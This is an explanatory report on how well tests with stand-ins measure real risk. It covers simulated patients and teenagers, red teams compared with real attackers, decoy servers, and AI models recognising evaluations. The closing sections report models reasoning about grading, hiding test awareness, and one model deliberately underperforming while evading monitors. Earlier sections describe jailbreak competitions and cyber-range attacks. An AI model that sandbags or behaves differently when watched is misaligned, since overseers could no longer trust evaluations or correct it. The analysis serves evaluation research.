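A lack of variety among simulated patients can make a test useless for some purposes. In one study, an AI agent interviewed simulated patients to work out which of eight symptoms they had. When the patients followed symptom profiles from real people, they lacked 18.8% of the symptoms on average. The agent correctly judged whether a symptom was present 96% to 98% of the time, while an agent that reported every symptom would have been correct about 81% of the time. When the patients were told only how severe their depression was, they had practically every symptom, so the test could not distinguish a careful agent from one that reported every symptom.

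The severity scores were also misleading, because models told to be mildly depressed typically answered like moderately depressed people. If the evaluator treats "mild" as the correct answer, the agent is marked wrong for accurately describing the patient it interviewed. The agent placed 20% to 26% of these patients in the intended category, compared with 42% to 61% of those with real profiles.

Using real profiles restored half to two thirds of the missing variety in the interviews. Evaluators of chatbot safety could also use real profiles, although a questionnaire doesn't record how someone brings up a symptom or what they leave out. These results don't show that the simulated users in SIM-VAIL and SAFE-Teen are equally uniform, since both tests use much richer descriptions than a severity label. However, SIM-VAIL used one model to play all 30 profiles, and SAFE-Teen used one model to play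 all its teenagers.

Simulated patients also change too predictably during a conversation. Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, compared seven models playing depressed patients with real people in depression-related conversations. Throughout the first 16 turns, over 40% of the people's messages were in a stage where the speaker repeats a problem without much reflection. The simulated patients were leaving that stage by about the third turn and became steadily more positive. A chatbot tested with such patients could seem helpful because they would have improved anyway.

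The human conversations in that study were crowd-sourced or acted, so the comparison doesn't establish how fast real patients change. The simulated patients also talked to a language model acting as therapist, which may have made them change faster, though the results were similar with a different model as therapist. SIM-VAIL is likely to err in the other direction, because its simulator was instructed to keep looking for a failure.

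### When the teenager pushes back

SAFE-Teen shows how much a result can depend on the user's reactions. When a chatbot refused something or set a limit, the simulated teenager accepted it in one copy of the conversation and kept asking, using emotional pressure, in another. Mock and colleagues ran the whole test twice, once with no added instructions and once with a prompt that told the chatbot the user was 13 to 17 and asked it to put safety first.

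| Limit | Rise in failures after pushback, no added prompt | Rise with the teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Help with substance misuse | 11.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Diagnosing a mental health condition | 11.8 points | 9.9 points |
| Advice on medication | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Diagnosing a physical condition | 7.3 points | 4.5 points |

Declining help had an even larger effect on the emotional dependence criterion. Without the prompt, chatbots encouraged dependence, or failed to reduce it, 17.6 points more often when the teenager turned down outside help than when the teenager accepted it. With the prompt, the difference was 1.6 points.

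Saved reasoning from nine of the chatbots helps to explain the effect. In 6% of the cases examined, the chatbot identified a risk but chose to skip or delay a step that the rubric required, almost always because the teenager had refused.

A test with the wrong mix of reactions will therefore give the wrong failure rate. Suppose half the simulated teenagers declined help but only a tenth of real ones would. Without the added prompt, the measured failure rate on emotional dependence would be about 7 points too high (0.4 × 17.6). With the prompt, the same mistake would add less than 1 point. Because the error depends on the system being tested, it could also distort a comparison between two systems.

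Nobody knows how common each simulated reaction is among real users. Clinicians chose which reactions to vary in each scenario, and Mock and colleagues don't present them as typical. In one published conversation, a simulated 14-year-old asks GPT-5.6 Luna to say that it loves them, and keeps asking when it declines or adds a qualification. On the seventh request, Luna replies with only "I love you". A lonely teenager might well be that persistent, or might log off after the second refusal.

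SAFE-Teen reports headline failure rates of 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. These figures don't assume how common each user reaction is, because a chatbot counts as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario. Each scenario has about nine versions on average. If a chatbot had an independent 10% chance of failing in each of nine versions, it would fail at least once 61% of the time. The real versions share their openings, so they aren't independent and the effect will be smaller. Even so, a teenager who had one conversation would probably meet a given failure less often than the 43.3% figure suggests. This way of counting is suited to finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure the failure rate in use.

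Other people in the user's life can have a similar influence. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which family or friends played down the symptoms in some scenarios. In borderline cases, this made the chatbot much more likely to change its advice (odds ratio 11.7), usually towards less urgent care. A test would miss this effect if its simulated patients never mentioned what family or friends thought.

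### Judging harm without a harmed person

The same reply can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event and is told to try a moderate calorie deficit. This is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

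To measure this effect, they collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's model o3 then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without any information about the user and then with a profile. No experts checked its scores. The table gives the range of average scores across the three chatbots.

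| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| High vulnerability | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

For highly vulnerable users, the scores fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe), although the answers were the same. A drop makes sense because people with little money or support have more to lose from advice that doesn't fit them. Its size is less certain, since a judge that reads a long list of hardships may lower its score partly because the profile sounds alarming. Only a comparison with expert judgements could show how much of the drop is due to this.

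Real users often mention their circumstances, which might let the chatbot adapt its advice. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts from the user's profile to the question and collected new answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about one point below the scores the judge gave without seeing a profile.

One likely reason for the gap is that the judge had all 14 facts in the profile while the chatbot had at most five. The chatbots may also have made too little use of the facts they had, and the profile's effect on the judge's scoring could account for some of the remaining gap. Giving the chatbot the full profile would help separate these explanations. It would also help to have the judge score advice that a professional had written for that client, since a score of only 4 would show that the problem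 was the judge's scoring.

Adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant had about the same effect as adding those that users said they would be most likely to mention. For health questions, the two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts, so the experiment could hardly have found a difference. The experiment also relied on what people said they would disclose when shown a list of 14 facts. Participants in the Oxford experiment had no such list and often left out things the chatbot needed to know.

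Human experts can't settle which replies are harmful, because they disagree too. In SAFE-Teen, three clinicians scored each of 30 conversations, and their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found it hard to agree on when a chatbot should ask about risks and when asking would introduce a worry that the teenager didn't have. In SIM-VAIL, the correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same reply was 0.41. The automated judge's correlation with a doctor was slightly higher, at 0.49, but this is a weak standard because a judge can match the average clinician and still fail to identify which replies lead to harm.

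In the formula for the real rate of harm, these judges are guessing at h, the chance that a bad reply leads to harm. The Oxford experiment got closer to measuring it by scoring the decision a person made after the conversation rather than the chatbot's text. A participant who received the right advice and ignored it counted as a failure, whereas a judge reading the transcript would have seen a good answer. The decision was still about an imaginary illness, but scoring only the text would have missed most of the gap between the models and their users.

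### The case for simulation

Testing with simulated users avoids exposing people at risk to possible harm. *PAIR-SAFE* gives a second reason for using them, which is the lack of real conversations suitable for controlled experiments.

Simulation also lets researchers rerun a conversation from an earlier point with one message changed, which they can't do with a real person. In SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and wrote a calmer version of the user message just before it. They then regenerated the chatbot's reply to both versions, and the reply to the calmer one was much less concerning. In a separate experiment, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were also less concerning, and still were five turns later.

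Experiments that compare two versions of a conversation need less realism than estimates of a failure rate, because the same simulator produces both versions and many of its faults cancel out. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), for example, uses a simulated counselling client mainly to compare ways of counselling under the same conditions, and doesn't treat the results as direct evidence of clinical effectiveness.

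Comparisons between chatbots are riskier, because the simulator may favour one of them. In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and also got the best safety score of the nine chatbots. When the researchers retested it with GPT-5 as both simulator and judge, Claude's average score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.90 on a scale from 1 to 10. That is still better than the 3.02 that GPT-5, the runner-up, scored in the original test. The researchers conclude that the choice of simulator and judge doesn't explain Claude's lead, which is probably right. But the two scores come from different set-ups, and GPT-5 might also have done better if it had played the users. Running all nine chatbots with both simulators would show whether the ranking depends on the simulator.

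The ethical argument for simulation also has limits. It doesn't rule out asking teenagers who are well whether anyone their age would write the simulated messages, or having people act out less distressing cases, as the participants in the Oxford experiment did.

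## Red teams compared with real attackers

SIM-VAIL's simulated patients were more persistent than most real patients. But persistence is part of a red team's job, so red teams are better compared with real attackers.

A red team succeeds when it produces a forbidden output or reaches an agreed point in a network. A real attacker wants money, secrets or disruption, so the whole operation has to work. Getting a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter is enough for a red team, but a fraudster also needs someone to pay. A red team also has to attack the system its client names, whereas a criminal who meets resistance can move on to a weaker chatbot or a company with older software.

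Attackers vary much more than red teams in time, skill and money. Red-team exercises usually last days or weeks. A bored teenager may give up after ten minutes, while an intelligence service may work on one target for years. But red teams often have help that attackers lack, such as documentation, a model with its safeguards switched off or a starting point inside the network.

The most important difference between red teams and real attackers is probably the fear of being caught. A red team has permission, so it loses little but time when an attempt fails. An attacker's failed attempt can lead to a banned account, an alerted security team or an arrest. Attackers therefore put effort into hiding, which a red team can skip if its only task is to get in.

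According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A red team that was realistic two years ago may still pursue the right goals but work too slowly to match current attackers.

### Who red-teamers are and what they try

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large collection of attacks on chatbots. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to get language models to say harmful things in conversation. They made 38,961 attacks, roughly 80% of which came from about 50 people. Discrimination and offensive language were among the most common subjects. The mix of subjects reflects what a few dozen people thought of trying, and it differs greatly from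 later reports of real misuse, which feature hacking and fraud.

Public competitions now attract far more attempts. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou, Lin and colleagues report 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, models that can take actions as well as write text. Over 60,000, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules. Competitors have a reason to reuse a working approach on as many agents as they can, so the 60,000 successes represent far fewer separate discoveries.

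Professional red-teamers are fewer than crowdworkers, but they bring specialist knowledge, such as the chemistry needed to tell whether a dangerous-sounding answer is correct. Companies also use programs as attackers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer worked and ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated red-teamers. A program can repeat such checks on every new version, which people would find tedious, but it may miss approaches its developers never considered.

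Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared manual and automated attacks on the same 30 challenges in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. Their data covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people. The success rate was 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones, although only 5.2% of participants used automation. Participants chose their own methods, so automated approaches may have succeeded more often partly because people who know how to automate an attack are more skilled.

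### What a clean result is worth

A red team that finds a failure proves that the failure is possible. If it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on who the testers were and how hard they tried. They may have missed a failure by chance, which Kaur's arithmetic covers, or because they lacked an attacker's skill, which more prompts of the same kind won't fix.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their own attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models. The defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks that the developers tried, but those attacks were much weaker than a determined opponent's.

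Even a large red-teaming effort with substantial rewards can fail to find a jailbreak without settling whether real attackers could find one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get a protected model to answer all ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none succeeded. Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

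The later version refused fewer harmless requests, so it may have been easier to break. The two results therefore don't prove that the first group overlooked a weakness. But nobody could have known from the first result alone how the later version would hold up against a different group.

A red team's clean result is much more useful if the evaluator reports the team's hours, skills, access and budget, because readers can then judge which attackers it covers. If outsiders find nothing in three thousand hours, that is good evidence that a lone amateur would fail too, but much weaker evidence that a government with a permanent staff would.

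### A company network that nobody was defending

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a test in which AI models played the attacker. Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it did not include a weak route for models to find. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could discover and exploit a route by themselves.

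GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its five-hour figure from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

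Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of ability. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out a success rate below about 78% under the same conditions. A real attack would take place under different conditions, though. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describe the main ones:

| Condition of the test | Likely effect, compared with a real attack |
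|---|---|
| Safeguards against hacking switched off | Easier than for a member of the public using the released model |
| Automated protection, but no security team watching or responding | Easier |
| More starting access than AISI intended, because of a configuration error | Easier than starting from outside |
| Security updates dating from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network, though many companies are also behind |
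| Small network without cloud services or real users | Fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No internet access | Probably harder |
| No human guiding the model | Harder than for a skilled criminal who uses the model as a tool |

The models had no login details, but they began in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The test is therefore good evidence about what such an attacker could do next, but weaker evidence about whether an attacker could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

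Because there were no defenders, it is unclear whether AISI's models could have gone unnoticed. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert security team time to react. But a security team may not react. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that red teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained extensive control at two live organisations, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to show how often defenders miss an attack, but the presence of a security team wouldn't necessarily have stopped AISI's models.

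GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than the other models' successes. Thesis9 notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success in each run. It would fail 12 independent runs in a row 28% of the time, but an attacker who could pay for 50 runs would have a 99.5% chance of getting in at least once. On a live network, each failed run would give the defenders another chance to notice. The simulation leaves out this risk, so making many attempts looks more attractive there than it would to a real attacker.

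AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This description fits what the models can do in such a network, but not the chance that an attack on a real company would succeed, because several of the conditions made the test easier.

### What records of misuse miss

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they detect, so evaluators can compare red teams with real attackers. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that government-backed hackers used its Gemini model mainly to work faster on tasks such as research and fixing code. A few tried to bypass its safeguards, mostly with little effort and jailbreaks that were already public, but they failed. OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious uses of AI likewise described attackers adding AI to old methods to save time. By then, the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

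The main exception that year was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign, which targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against only a few. The attackers resembled an ambitious red team much more than the hackers in Google's report did.

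A year later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described attacks by AI agents on organisations in several sectors. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The attackers used software originally built for red teams, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

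This is compatible with AISI's finding that both Astra models did original security research. AISI switched off the safeguards on very strong models and gave them a well-protected target. The attackers in the NCSC's account generally had weaker tools, and they had little reason to look for new weaknesses while old ones still worked. A red team that tries only novel attacks would therefore be a poor guide to the incidents of autumn 2026.

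However, records of misuse contain only what someone noticed. The NCSC says current AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, so its records are likely to overrepresent them. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders notice 90% of noisy attacks and 10% of stealthy ones, and their records contain 95 noisy attacks and 5 stealthy ones. The real numbers would be about 106 and 50, so stealthy attacks would make up about a third of all attacks but only a twentieth of the records. Transcripts from grooming stings also underrepresent wary offenders.

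An AI company also sees only what happens on its own service. If a criminal runs an open model on a private computer, no company has a record of the conversation. Companies choose which cases to publish, and readers can't tell from them how much misuse went undetected. The reports can show that a kind of misuse exists, much as a red team can show that a failure is possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common that misuse is.

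Records also lag behind events. As of 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two statements are about different quantities, but a reader who relied on the first might have concluded that little was happening.

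Some accounts of attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech (2026), disputes vendors' claims that AI has given attackers a new "machine speed" that only AI can counter. He points out that automated attacks have been common for decades, starting with a self-spreading program in 1988. This is a fair objection to claims of novelty, but it doesn't rule out the rise that the NCSC describes, since old kinds of attack can still become cheaper and more frequent.

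### Real attackers and decoy servers

Security researchers set up decoy servers, which are computers exposed to the internet so that attackers will try to break in. The researchers can then record attacks that an ordinary victim might never notice. The attackers are real and only the victim is a stand-in, as in a grooming sting.

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, fixed two serious flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. Attackers had already begun trying to exploit them, and several groups were watching with decoys:

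| Who ran the decoys | Design | Attacks recorded | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeq, to 22 October | Recorded attempts but could not be breached | Attempts from nine addresses | None possible |
| Adel Karimi at Perplexity, reported 26 October | Vulnerable, in a set-up that deliberately favoured attackers | No total reported | 35 |
| GreyNoise, to 28 October | Included vulnerable servers | 209,276 attempts | 2, both from one address |

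These figures depend heavily on how the researchers built their decoys. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) could not have reported a breach. Karimi's 35 breaches prove that the attack worked on a real server, but not that it worked reliably elsewhere. Karimi also stressed this limit, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

The totals in GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) come to about one breach per 105,000 attempts. This rate doesn't measure the risk to a vulnerable server, because the attempts probably include many against decoys that were not vulnerable, and many attackers were using code that didn't work. If one attacker had a working method and the rest did not, the average would be too low for that attacker and too high for the others.

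There was little sign of harm to real organisations. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell bug, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Experts said that most of the public attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) used sensors at 771 organisations and found requests from 1,187 addresses in five days, but no mass exploitation.

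Some of the confusion came from the word "exploitation". Hutchins told Greig that some companies used it for targeted attacks by skilled groups and others for failed mass attempts. Two security companies also withdrew early reports that linked a successful attack to the flaws. Records of attacks can therefore contain false alarms as well as gaps.

There was no mass exploitation, but on 28 October Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and had breached a network with ties to the US government. Karimi's result was an early warning even though the servers were unusually easy to attack, but the 35 breaches didn't show that websites everywhere were being breached.

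### Everyday users and patient attackers

Red-team results can greatly overstate how dangerous a system is to ordinary users. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and 3% of attacks succeed, as in the competition between AI agents and their attackers, attacks would cause three failures per million conversations. Reading the 3% as a general failure rate would therefore overstate the risk from attacks by a factor of 10,000, even before accounting for red teams' preference for difficult prompts.

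The same 3% understates the danger from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may block the account long before the hundredth. But a well-funded attacker can open new accounts, hire specialists and keep a successful method secret until it is most useful. The attacker can also bribe an employee, which a red team's contract would normally forbid.

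The success rate also changes over time. Once a skilled attacker shares a working tool, people who couldn't have built it can use it. During the PHP episode, Hutchins warned that several groups probably already had lists of vulnerable servers and lacked only a reliable attack. A low success rate measured in such a week could be out of date within days.

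## When the target recognizes the test

A target that recognizes a stand-in may stop behaving as it would with real people. The resulting error in a measured failure rate is roughly:

error = d · Δ

Here d is the share of cases in which the target notices early enough to react, and Δ is how much noticing changes its failure rate. If 10% of doctors notice and their failure rate falls by 20 points as a result, the measured rate will be 2 points too low.

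### How often clinicians notice

Researchers who use standardized patients usually measure detection with a survey. *Using unannounced standardised patients to obtain data on quality of care* (Wiseman, Lagarde and colleagues, 2019) explains that researchers ask clinicians after the visits to describe any patients they suspected of being fake, including their symptoms, gender and age. These details help show whether the clinician suspected the actor or an unusual real patient. In most studies, clinicians correctly suspect at most 5% of the actors.

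*Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* gives a detection rate of 3% for three reports. All three use the same 160 visits to 20 doctors, so they amount to one result, based on about five detected visits. In a later study by Luck and Peabody, who both worked on the first, doctors detected the actors in 27 of 40 visits. A low detection rate in one study therefore doesn't guarantee that the same team's actors will go unnoticed in the next.

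The rate also depends on what researchers count as detection. In 2003 and 2004, 18 actors made 298 covert visits to 152 primary care doctors in three US cities. They described symptoms of either major depression or a milder reaction to stress, and some asked for an antidepressant. Within two weeks of each visit, the doctor reported on a form whether they had "suspected" an actor. The detection rate was 5% counting only unambiguous detections and 23.6% counting any degree of suspicion.

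Neither figure is the right value for d, because a doctor who realizes a week later that a patient was an actor can't have treated the actor differently. Doctors identified the actor before or during the visit in 12.8% of cases. *Recognizing and Managing Depression in Primary Care* (1999) had a similar problem with timing. Three weeks after the last visit, the researchers told doctors that actors had come and asked them to name or describe the patient. Doctors detected 22.8% of the actors, but mostly at the end of the second visit or in retrospect. The question may have prompted some of these detections, since a doctor who learns that an actor came will try to remember an odd patient.

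A long delay before asking about suspicion probably lowers the reported rate, because people forget. In a study in Senegal, *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?*, researchers phoned health workers about eight weeks after the visits, and the workers reported suspicion in 8.6% of consultations. About two thirds of these workers had learned that actors would come within the next six to eight months, which might have made them more alert.

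Some researchers don't ask their targets whether they suspected a test. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, actors consulted 594 Chinese doctors online. None of the doctors voiced any suspicion, so the researchers took the detection rate to be zero. A doctor who had doubts but kept quiet would count as fooled. The study also left out 273 consultations in which the doctor gave no diagnosis, prescription or referral, and these would include any doctor who suspected a test and stopped replying.

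| Visits | How researchers measured detection | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003–04 | Form within two weeks | 5% certain, 23.6% with any suspicion |
| US, published 1999 | Told doctors about the visits three weeks after the last one, then asked them to identify the actor | 22.8% |
| Senegal | Phone call after about eight weeks | 8.6% |
| China, online | Counted only suspicions that doctors voiced | 0% |

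The differences in the table may be due as much to the surveys as to the actors. *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices* describes a way to avoid hindsight. The researchers told pharmacists beforehand to phone if they suspected a visit, and to give the date, the time and the drug they had dispensed. But pharmacists with only a vague suspicion may not call, and knowing about the phone line gives them a reason to watch for actors.

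### Whether suspicion changes care

The American depression study of 2003 and 2004 also examined whether suspicion changed the doctors' behaviour. Doctors who had spotted the actor in time rarely believed this had affected what they did. But when doctors were highly suspicious, they referred actors to mental health professionals more often. The researchers found no such difference in antidepressant prescribing or follow-up advice.

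A referral could mean that the doctor was being more careful, or wanted to hand off a patient whose story seemed inconsistent. Nobody assigned suspicion at random, so something else about those visits may have caused both the suspicion and the referral. The doctors' own view of their behaviour is weak evidence, because people often don't know what influenced them.

The lack of a difference in prescribing is also weak evidence, because only about 70 visits aroused any suspicion. If doctors prescribed an antidepressant in about half of all visits, the rates in suspected and unsuspected visits would have to differ by almost 20 percentage points for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

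Researchers don't need to know Δ precisely if d is small. If suspicion raised quality of care by 13 points, as open observation did in Tanzania, a detection rate of 12.8% would make doctors look only about 1.7 points better than they are. With a detection rate of 27 in 40, the error would be almost 9 points.

Comparisons between groups are even more reliable when detection is equally common in both. In the Senegalese experiment, health workers reported eight suspicions in one group and nine in the other, so detection is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups.

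### Offenders who notice and leave

An offender who suspects he is chatting with a police officer can stop writing, whereas a doctor who suspects that a patient is an actor will normally finish the consultation. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2024), in *Are You a Cop?*, examined 20 chats between offenders and officers posing as minors, and 20 between offenders and real minors. They looked for what had made offenders suspicious of the officers, then checked whether the same things appeared in the chats with real minors.

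Offenders became suspicious around four broad themes: the persona's own caution about risk, avoidance, details of the offence and the evidence, and proof of identity. Similar topics came up in the chats with real minors without making the offender suspicious, but they occurred alongside clear boundaries, the child's own worries about risk, technical problems, or a close relationship with personal disclosures. Evidently, the topic alone does not reveal an officer. An offender who already has a relationship with a child probably has less reason to doubt an awkward reply than one who has just met the other person.

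The offender's suspicion also changed how the officers behaved. They tried to recover by appeasing the offender, blaming technology, reacting emotionally or raising worries of their own. For the rest of such a chat, the officer is partly trying to repair the deception, which a real child would not need to do.

Ringenberg and colleagues set out to identify the triggers, and their 20 officer chats can't show how often offenders notice. Transcripts of successful stings can't show this either, because they exclude offenders who noticed and left. Suppose 40 of 100 adults who contact a decoy become suspicious, and 30 of those leave. Only 10 of the remaining 70 transcripts would involve a suspicious offender, so a researcher with only those transcripts would put the detection rate at 14% instead of 40%. The triggers that researchers find in such transcripts may also be the milder ones, which officers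 managed to explain away.

### How easily a model can tell a test from real use

AI models recognize conventional tests far more easily than doctors recognize actors. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared replayed conversations, in which the model wrote a new reply to the opening of a real conversation, with real ChatGPT conversations and six groups of conventional tests.

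The researchers showed each complete transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or from a test. This detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test runs as tests, depending on the group, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.12% of the replayed ones.

They also had language models monitor the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before it replied. One monitor recorded whether GPT-5.2 had written that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another checked for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as how someone will grade the answer.

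| GPT-5.2 conversations | Detector labels it a test | Model states that it is in an alignment test | Model reasons about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

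Scheming is secretly pursuing a goal the developers did not intend, and reward hacking is getting a good score through a loophole instead of doing the task.

The detector's results show what GPT-5.2 can do when asked. The model taking the tests was not asked whether it was being tested, saw only the conversation up to that point, and may never have considered the question. Recognizing a test is also harmless in some cases. A model that recognizes that a question comes from an exam such as AIME, a mathematics competition, still has to solve it.

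The detector relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. These conversations look like tests, so a simulated user who behaved like these people would sometimes seem fake too.

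The 26.80% rate for scheming tests pools 15 sets of tests, but most of the stated awareness comes from one large set about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 43.68%. In eight of the 15 sets, GPT-5.2 never stated that it was in a test. If each set counted equally, the average rate would be about 4.5%.

The choice of measure matters even more for reward hacking. The model rarely stated that its alignment was under test, but it reasoned about grading or oversight in three quarters of the runs. An evaluator who tracked only explicit statements would conclude that the model almost never detected these tests. In the surveys of doctors, too, the same cases could give a low or high rate depending on what counted as detection.

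None of the three measures shows a change in behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had the monitors rate how much the metagaming had affected the model's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests and 72.7 in tests for reward hacking, compared with 0.08 in real use. These scores are the monitors' impressions of the reasoning and the actions. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare what the model did with what it would have done without those thoughts.

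### Newer models and silent awareness

Stated awareness has increased in several newer models. In the system card (safety report) published with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic says the model shows significantly more of it than earlier models. The model's internal activity also appears largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic adds that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

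A model can also recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card that also covers the related Claude Mythos 5, reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model does not always put into words. Researchers can look for silent awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports awareness in about 29% of scenarios by this kind of measure. The notes suggest that the model's behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide. That is reasonable, but those scenarios may also differ in other ways, such as by being less extreme.

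OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has both problems. Transformer, a news site, reports that Astra stated its awareness of being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although it generally puts less of its thinking into words. Astra may therefore recognize tests more often than it states. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it.

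A fall in stated awareness is therefore hard to interpret. In real ChatGPT use, one of OpenAI's measures of it fell from 10.3 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. The newer model may have mistaken fewer real conversations for tests, or it may have mentioned its suspicions less often.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before its release, concluded that because of this awareness, low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". This is right about clean results, because both a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one that hides it during tests would produce them. It applies less to failures, because misbehaviour is strong evidence against a model even when the model recognizes the test.

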